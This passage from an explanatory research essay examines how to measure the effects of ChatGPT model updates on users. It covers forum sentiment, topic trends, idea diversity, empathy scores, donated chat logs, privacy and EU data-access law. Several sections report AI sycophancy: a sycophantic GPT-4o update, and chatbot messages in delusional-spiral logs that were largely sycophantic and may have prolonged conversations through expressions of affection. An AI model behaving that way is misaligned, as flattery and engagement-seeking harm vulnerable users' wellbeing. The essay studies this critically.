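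Lee and colleagues argue that GPT-5 probably caused the slower shifts too, because talk of model changes jumped at its release. The jump shows that members noticed the release, but it is much weaker evidence about what caused shifts over the following months, when other things were also happening. In late September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models partway through an emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. Threads about this rerouting were among the least pleasant in the sample. The statistical model has only one break, on 7 August, so its estimate of GPT-5's effect includes the effect of these threads.

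The way the researchers collected posts could also affect the slope of the line. Reddit limits each request to 1,000 posts, so they took the highest-rated posts and the newest ones, then added others by the same users. Older posts in the sample were therefore more likely to be popular, while the newest posts, which the researchers collected after August, were included whatever their rating. Suppose popular posts score 0.65 for pleasantness and ordinary ones 0.60. If the share of popular posts in the sample fell from 80% to 20%, the average would drop from 0.64 to 0.61 even if the forum's mood stayed the same. That is about as much as the real series fell in 100 days.

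A similar forum whose members mostly use Replika would make a useful comparison, since GPT-5 didn't replace their companions. If posts there also turned gloomier in August, the cause would more likely be the press attention or something happening on Reddit.

Even a perfect sample of posts wouldn't measure how the members were doing. Losing a companion is a strong reason to post, and contented members may stay quiet. Some of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed preferred private groups because public forums attracted trolls. Some people in the interviews and survey liked GPT-5, including one who found their companion "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

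This problem is more extreme in Wu's study. It uses 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, so almost by definition it covers people who cared about losing the model. The posts can show why they objected, but not what share of GPT-4o's users felt the same way.

### Three years of posts on r/ChatGPT

The much larger forum r/ChatGPT attracts a broader range of users. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label the topics of 137,154 posts from December 2022 to November 2025. The share of posts about feeling attached to an AI rose from 0.6% in January 2023 to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. The share about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% to 3.0% by November 2025.

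To date these rises, the researchers fitted each topic with a line that could bend only when OpenAI released a major model:

share of posts = *a* + sum over releases of *g* × (days since that release, or 0 before it)

Each *g* is the change in slope, or bend, at one release. A bend counted if it appeared in at least half of 100 repeat fits, each on a random resample of the posts. The trend lines for both topics bent upwards on 13 May 2024, the day GPT-4o came out.

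That sounds more exact than it is. The line could bend at only twelve dates, and the next one after 13 May was 30 July, when OpenAI released a new voice mode. A rise that began in early June would probably have been dated to GPT-4o's release. So might one caused by ChatGPT's memory feature, which OpenAI rolled out in April. The researchers also averaged the data over 30 days, which blurs any sudden change. Dai and colleagues say they aren't making formal causal claims, though they find it striking that the lines for so many emotional topics bent at about the same time.

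New users are another possible explanation. ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose by 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o, according to estimates that Wu cites, so the release may have brought in people who wanted a companion from the start. The typical author in the r/ChatGPT data posted only once, so researchers can't follow most of them from one model to the next. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) gives an example from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, where trends across all users reflected differences between people who had started at different dates, rather than similar changes in individuals.

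A topic's share of posts can also move in the opposite direction to its use. Posts about programming became rarer on r/ChatGPT, probably because programming with ChatGPT had become too ordinary to mention. Emotional topics, by contrast, can be overrepresented. In the week after GPT-5's release, 1,332 of the forum's 4,898 posts were complaints about the change, and at least 406 of those (30%) involved therapy, companionship or a sense of loss, whereas OpenAI's researchers had put companionship and other emotional topics at about 2% of ChatGPT messages. Dai and colleagues take the gap as a sign of how much these uses matter to people, but it doesn't measure how many users were harmed.

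Forums may be more useful as an early warning. Dai and colleagues designed a monitoring system called PuLSE, which repeatedly tests whether a topic has become more common while limiting the risk of false alarms. When they ran it on the old data, it raised an alert about therapy posts on 29 October 2024, six months before the sycophantic GPT-4o update made the subject front-page news. But they already knew which topic to watch when they ran this test, and a version that had learned its topics only from posts up to March 2023 never raised the alert. Even so, a company that got such a warning could have started asking users about emotional reliance while it had time to run a holdout.

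### A kink in the diversity of ideas

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) tests the hypothesis that models learn opinions from people and repeat them back, gradually making people's ideas more alike. If so, each update trained on newer human data should make the diversity of people's ideas fall faster. The paper looks for this effect in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a public website offering ChatGPT models.

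They used a language model to extract over five million ideas from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related ideas on neighbouring branches. Their main measure is 1 if the ideas in a set of messages are all unrelated and 0 if all are identical. They focused on the 2.5% of ideas that touched most on morality, politics or religion.

A regression kink design compares the slope just before a date with the slope just after it. If diversity was falling by 0.001 per week before an update and by 0.003 per week afterwards, the kink is −0.002. The design assumes that most confounders, such as a gradual change in who visits the site, don't change pace on the exact day of an update. It has an advantage here because the website usually switched versions later than OpenAI released them, so the publicity and the new model didn't arrive on the same day.

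On the main measure, diversity turned significantly downwards at all three updates with enough data. The result for the last, an update to GPT-3.5, was fragile, because diversity fell significantly on only two of six measures.

The researchers then followed the most active 1% of users, adjusting for who the users were, their language, the date and other factors. They estimated in six ways how each further update affected a person's diversity. All six estimates were negative, but only two were statistically significant, and the main measure was not one of them (p = 0.07). The six estimates also aren't independent confirmations, because they come from largely the same conversations measured differently.

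Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and acknowledge that something else could have changed at the same time. The start of a school term, for instance, quickly changes what students ask about. Placebo tests on dates without an update could show how often equally large kinks appear anyway. Even if an update did cause the kink, people may just have used the new version for a narrower range of purposes. Someone who spends a month asking about one election may still hold their other opinions.

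### Comparing people on the same version

Tribbia's alternative to a holdout can also be used when everyone gets a new version at once, since it compares users whose main tasks improved by different amounts. For each person, Tribbia calculates

exposure = sum over types of task of (share of the person's use × the version's quality at that task)

and then subtracts the average exposure of everyone on that version. Anything that affects all users equally, such as a general rise in interest after a launch, drops out.

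In Tribbia's simulated data, the quality of coding rises from 3.50 to 4.41 after the update, and that of creative writing from 2.79 to 3.77. For someone who spends 80% of their time coding and 20% writing, the weighted average rises from 3.36 to 4.28. With the shares reversed, it rises from 2.93 to 3.90. The shares come from the weeks before the update and stay fixed, because people may do more coding once the model gets better at it. The 81% to 88% recovery mentioned earlier depends on fixing the shares. When they could change every week, the method recovered only 62% of the true effect on how many days people were active. Correcting for errors in the fixed shares brought the estimate to 102% of the true effect.

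The method assumes that coders and writers would have changed in similar ways without the update. In the example, the coder's exposure is 0.43 points higher than the writer's under the old version and 0.38 points higher under the new one, so most of the difference existed before the update. The method therefore largely compares people who code with people who write. Tribbia adjusts for how active people were beforehand, but the two groups may also differ in other ways.

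One of Tribbia's checks shows how hard this would be to detect. The quality of the next version shouldn't affect what people do now, so using it in the formula should show no effect. The formula showed a strong effect anyway, because the next version's scores were almost perfectly correlated with the current version's (r = 0.97). The test would be more useful if some abilities got worse while others improved.

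For GPT-5, a researcher might compare people who had used GPT-4o mostly for personal conversations with people who had used it mostly for spreadsheets. But the first group may have started those conversations during a difficult time and been recovering anyway. The protests were also largely about companionship, so the publicity would have affected the two groups differently.

### Whether the newer models lost empathy

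It helps to know what changed in the model itself. Many protesters felt that GPT-4o's successors had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* by sending the same scripted messages to three OpenAI models. They ran each of 14 emotional scenarios five times per model, and an automated judge scored the replies out of 10.

| | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
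| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not significant (p = 0.115), but the other two differences were. If the conversations are treated as independent, the 95% interval for GPT-5-mini's empathy score minus GPT-4o's runs from about −0.1 to +0.3, so a large loss of empathy on this scale is unlikely.

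The scale may not have measured what people missed about the old model, though. Some of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed mourned GPT-4o's humour and spontaneity, which a model can lose while remaining empathetic. Keeman and Keeman also instructed every model to "be warm", which could have hidden a difference in their default manner. The judge came from Michael Keeman's company, and nobody had yet checked its scores against human experts' scores.

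The models tested may also have been the wrong ones. GPT-5-mini is smaller than the GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Wu notes that OpenAI never offered developers a permanent copy of the later version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT's users knew, and withdrew the temporary one on 17 February 2026. Outside researchers can no longer test that version.

If the result holds, it is less likely that users became unhappier because the replies were less empathetic. They may still have been unhappy, because losing a familiar companion can hurt even if the replacement is just as kind. Someone who first tried ChatGPT after the switch would feel no such loss.

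Researchers can also use the scores to decide where to look for real effects. If the model improved mainly at recognising a crisis, any benefit should be concentrated among people who were in one. If mood fell just as much among people who only used ChatGPT for spreadsheets, the likely cause would be the news, the season or some other change that week.

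## Donated and linked chat logs

To connect a model version with a change in its users, researchers need to know which version each person used, when they used it and how they were doing. Companies have records of use but seldom ask about loneliness or skill. Outside researchers can ask these questions, but they usually have to rely on what people report about their use.

People's reports of their own AI use can be very inaccurate. Sehgal and colleagues asked 504 workers on Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies, whether they had ever used AI to help complete an online study. Only 11% said yes, but the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 other workers showed that 68% had done so. All 408 donors used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with about 63% of the survey sample. That difference explains only part of the gap, because if the weekly users in the survey behaved like the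 donors, at least 43% of the sample should have said yes.

Embarrassment doesn't seem to be the main reason, because a version of the question that concealed individual answers gave 14%. People may have forgotten, or thought that one quick question didn't count. The 68% may also be too high. The donors used ChatGPT during an average of 31 studies each, and a language model classified whether ChatGPT had helped with each study, so a single error could wrongly count someone as having used AI this way.

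Survey answers also depend on the question. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a website where people chat with invented characters. Only 12% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "companion".

### Two ways to join use to outcomes

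In data donation, users request their own records from a company and give them to researchers. They export a file of past conversations, remove their profile details and anything else they want to keep private, and upload the rest with their answers to a survey. The researchers then strip out any remaining names and phone numbers. For the Character.AI study, Zhang and colleagues wrote a browser extension that let people review and redact their chats on their own computers before uploading them. The team paid participants $4 for the survey and another $20 for the chats.

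In log linkage, the company invites users to a survey, asks permission to match their answers to its records, and combines the two using each person's account number. It can then delete the number and keep only labels or totals, much as OpenAI did when it linked survey answers to ChatGPT use. Linkage takes less effort from users than donation does, but the company decides what to ask and what to publish. Donation only needs the company to let users export their logs, and it can cover several companies at once.

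*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the chat histories of 300 people who had each had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. The histories cover December 2022 to January 2026 and contain about 825,000 exchanges, with the time and the model used for each. After GPT-4o came out in May 2024, the share of participants who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month rose from about 40% to nearly 70% by mid-2025.

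The share of people who have a companionable exchange at least once can rise just because people use ChatGPT more. If 2% of everyone's exchanges are companionable, someone who has 20 exchanges a month has a 33% chance of at least one, and someone who has 60 has a 70% chance. The average share of each person's exchanges that are companionable is a better measure, and it rose from 5.7% to 9.1%. Part of that rise may also be an artefact, because GPT-4o labelled the exchanges after reading whole conversations, including ChatGPT's replies. A chattier model might therefore have made the same user look more companionable.

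### Working out who used which version

An exported history can show each person's exposure to a version, meaning how much they used it and when. The researcher sorts the replies by date, groups them by model name and calculates

exposure to a version in a week = replies from that version ÷ all replies that week

The number of replies matters as well, since one message can produce an exposure of 100%.

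One model name may cover several versions. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 (HH) and the version before it (GG) were both versions of GPT-4o. If both appear as GPT-4o in an export, researchers can tell them apart by release date. The table shows an invented user who received 100 GPT-4o replies in ten days.

| Dates in April 2025 | Replies | Version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21–23 | 30 | GG |
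| 24–25, during the release | 15 | GG or HH |
| 26–27 | 25 | HH |
| 28–29, during the withdrawal | 20 | HH or GG |
| 30 | 10 | GG |

This person received between 25 and 60 replies from HH. The range would be wider for anyone who might have been in OpenAI's A/B test, because test users had HH before the release. OpenAI could get the exact number from its own logs.

Histories can also have gaps, because people delete conversations or use a second account at work. An empty week therefore isn't necessarily a week without AI, so Sehgal and colleagues ignored any period before a donor's first visible message or after their last. The Character.AI histories are harder to use for this purpose, because participants chose which chats to share. The histories also span more than two years, and Zhang and colleagues had no record of how the company changed its models in that time.

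Combining exports from several assistants would show whether someone who stopped using ChatGPT gave up AI or moved to Claude. Researchers would convert each file to the same table format, with one row per reply giving the donor's code, the time, the assistant and the model. If a file doesn't name the model, researchers may be able to identify it from the reply's date and the company's release notes, but not if users could choose between models.

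The nearest precedent is a collection of ChatGPT histories donated by users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, report 1,252 donors. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, analysed 1,057 of them. 212 of the Indian donors also donated their Google Search and YouTube histories, so at least some people will donate records from more than one company.

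### Who donates

Of the 1,131 people in the Character.AI survey, 237 donated chats. With other characteristics held constant, donors were more likely to be single, had used the site for longer, disclosed more to chatbots and had lower well-being. It's unclear whether donors were heavier users, because the paper's text describes them that way but its regression shows that heavier users were less likely to donate.

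Zhang and colleagues adjusted for these differences using a Heckman correction, which tries to allow for unmeasured reasons for donating. Suppose that people who feel misunderstood are both unhappier and keener to show someone their chats. Then

expected well-being of a donor = prediction from measured characteristics + *c* × *λ*

*λ* depends on how likely that person was to donate, given what the researchers measured. It equals φ(*z*) ÷ Φ(*z*), where Φ(*z*) is the probability of donating, expressed as the area under a standard bell curve to the left of *z*, and φ(*z*) is the curve's height at *z*. Someone who donated despite having only a 10% chance of doing so probably had a strong unmeasured reason, and their *λ* is 1.75. For someone with a 50% chance, it is 0.80. The researchers estimate *c* from the data. A negative *c* means that the unmeasured reasons for donating are associated with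 lower well-being, and including the *λ* term keeps those reasons from distorting the other estimates.

To correct convincingly for who chooses to donate, researchers need something that affects whether people donate but not their well-being. Zhang and colleagues predicted donation from length of use, gender, age and relationship status, all of which are also in their model of well-being. Their correction therefore depends on assuming that the unmeasured influences follow a bell curve, which nobody can check. It would be better to offer people either $10 or $30 for their chats, with the amount chosen at random, after they had answered the well-being questions.

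The study's main result doesn't depend on the correction, though. Companionship use was associated with lower well-being both among the donors and in the whole sample, where the researchers measured that use from survey answers.

In an October 2026 study by Sehgal and colleagues, 767 of 2,884 eligible Prolific workers donated their ChatGPT histories. The researchers then asked those 767 for their Prolific records, and 425 donated them. These 425 had a median of 0.252 ChatGPT conversations a day, almost the same as the 0.259 among those who donated only their ChatGPT histories. The comparison leaves out the 2,117 people who never donated, so it is weak evidence about them.

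Some studies choose donors who had bad experiences with chatbots. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, obtained the histories of 19 people through a survey about chatbot harms and a support group, and excluded any that showed no sign of delusions. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained markers of sycophancy, but without histories from ordinary users, we can't tell whether that is unusual. The logs are more useful for seeing how such conversations develop. For example, expressions of romantic interest or friendship tended to come before much longer exchanges. These expressions may prolong conversations, but people who are already absorbed in a conversation may also be more likely to make them, so the pattern is worth testing in a trial.

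### Adding a source of random variation

Chat logs measure exposure but don't by themselves identify a cause. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) joined 766 donors' histories to a depression questionnaire. People with at least moderate symptoms had 14.2% of their conversations between 11 pm and 5 am, compared with 9.7% for everyone else. Late-night chatting might worsen depression, but poor sleep among depressed people could also explain the difference. The questionnaire covered only the previous two weeks, so it can't show whether symptoms or heavy use came first, and the paper makes no causal claim.

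The logs also cannot replace the questionnaire. When the researchers tried to identify people with symptoms from their language, only 34% of those flagged by the best method had symptoms, compared with 25% of all donors.

A causal study needs people's exposure to the model to vary for reasons unrelated to how they are doing. Researchers could recruit a panel before a release, ask its members a few questions every week, and collect monthly exports of their chat logs from every assistant they use. If the company cooperates, it can give a random half of the panel the new version. If the company doesn't cooperate but users can choose between models, the researchers can encourage a random half to pick a particular one.

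Comparing the two halves gives the intention-to-treat effect, and the logs show how much the assignment changed what people used.

effect per 100 replies = difference in average loneliness ÷ difference in hundreds of replies from the new version

Suppose that people assigned to the new version receive an average of 300 replies from it. The others receive 60, through accounts at work, and end up 0.6 points less lonely. The first group received 240 more replies, so the effect is 0.6 ÷ 2.4 = 0.25 points of added loneliness per 100 replies. Without the logs, a researcher might assume that the others never used the new version and get 0.2. The formula assumes that every reply adds the same amount and that the assignment affects loneliness only through those replies.

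The whole panel answers the survey, but logs from a smaller group are enough to estimate how much the assignment changed use, provided that group is typical of the panel. The researchers should ask people for consent to share their logs before assigning versions. Otherwise, people who grow attached to the new version might become less willing to share their chats, and the donors in the two halves would no longer be comparable.

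Researchers could also use the same panel to study an outside change, such as the withdrawal of a model. They would group people by how much they used the model before the announcement, because later use is partly a response to the news. They would then compare how loneliness changed among its heavy users and among equally heavy users of another model, and run a placebo test on the earlier weeks. This method would have suited the retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026, though researchers would have had to seek out its few remaining daily users.

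Researchers can also add chat exports to existing panel studies, which is probably the cheapest way to start. If the participants in Folk and Dunn's year-long study of loneliness donated their chat histories now, the researchers could work out which model versions each person had used between surveys.

### What consent and redaction leave exposed

A donor who shares their chat logs can't consent for the other people mentioned in them, such as a sister whose divorce they described. Karnam and colleagues found personal data in 35% of conversations, and details about family and friends were among the most common kinds. Asking everyone mentioned for permission would be impractical, and contacting them could reveal what the donor had said. Karnam and colleagues keep the histories on secure servers and plan to delete them within three years of finishing the project. This limits the risk to the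 people mentioned but doesn't let them decide whether their information is shared.

Chat logs also reveal a lot about their donors after names are removed. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which donors directly stated facts such as their age, gender or religion, then used a language model to predict each person's country, gender and age group from the remaining messages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group.

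The model misclassified half of the women as men and correctly identified nobody aged 45 or over. Country may have been the easiest to guess partly because many Brazilians write in Portuguese. Knowing that a donor is a young Nigerian man doesn't reveal his name, but combining that with an unusual job or a rare illness might.

Zaman and Hoque found personal health information in 21% of the conversations they studied, even though a program had already replaced names, places and phone numbers with generic labels. Deleting this information would protect donors but would also remove much of what a researcher studying well-being wants to know.

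Researchers can measure exposure without collecting any text. A program on the donor's computer could read the export and send them only the time, assistant and model name for each reply. Because the times reveal when someone sleeps, the program could round them to the nearest week. If researchers need to know what people talked about, the program could label the conversations and send the labels instead of the text, though this would lose some accuracy.

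### Legal routes to the data

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to ask a company for the personal data it holds about them. This right covers data from AI assistants, and Karnam and colleagues relied on it for their study. But about half of their participants lived in the United States and presumably depended on OpenAI's willingness to provide an export.

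Article 20, the right to data portability, lets people obtain the data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable form and pass it to someone else, such as a researcher. This data includes their messages, but perhaps not the model's replies or name, which researchers need to measure exposure. Both rights belong to the user, so researchers have to persuade each donor separately.

The right of access may become narrower. A proposed EU reform could restrict requests made for purposes other than data protection, and donating chats to science might count as such a purpose. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports warnings that the reform would weaken workers' rights. The version EU governments agreed in October 2026 looks less restrictive. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a company could treat a request as excessive if it showed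 "an abusive intention", such as flooding the company with identical requests to cause harm. That version also includes some exemptions for scientific research. The reform was not yet law in November 2026.

A second law, the Digital Services Act, gives researchers their own rights to data, but only from very large platforms and search engines. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT was the first AI assistant to be designated (Mondaq, *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*), and the designation doesn't give researchers access to data from rivals such as Claude. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

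*What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that Article 40(4) of the act will then let officially vetted researchers request data to study systemic risks, including risks to mental well-being. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Article 40(12) requires no vetting but covers only publicly accessible data, so it won't help with private chats.

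It is unclear whether any of this applies to ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. The designation is based on ChatGPT's web search, which had about 159 million monthly users in the EU, and many chats don't involve a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission has not yet ruled on this.

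If that argument succeeds, vetted researchers might do better to ask for the results of OpenAI's A/B tests instead of chat logs. A table of outcomes by model version would let them compare randomly assigned groups of users without seeing anyone's conversations, though it would include only the outcomes OpenAI had chosen to measure.
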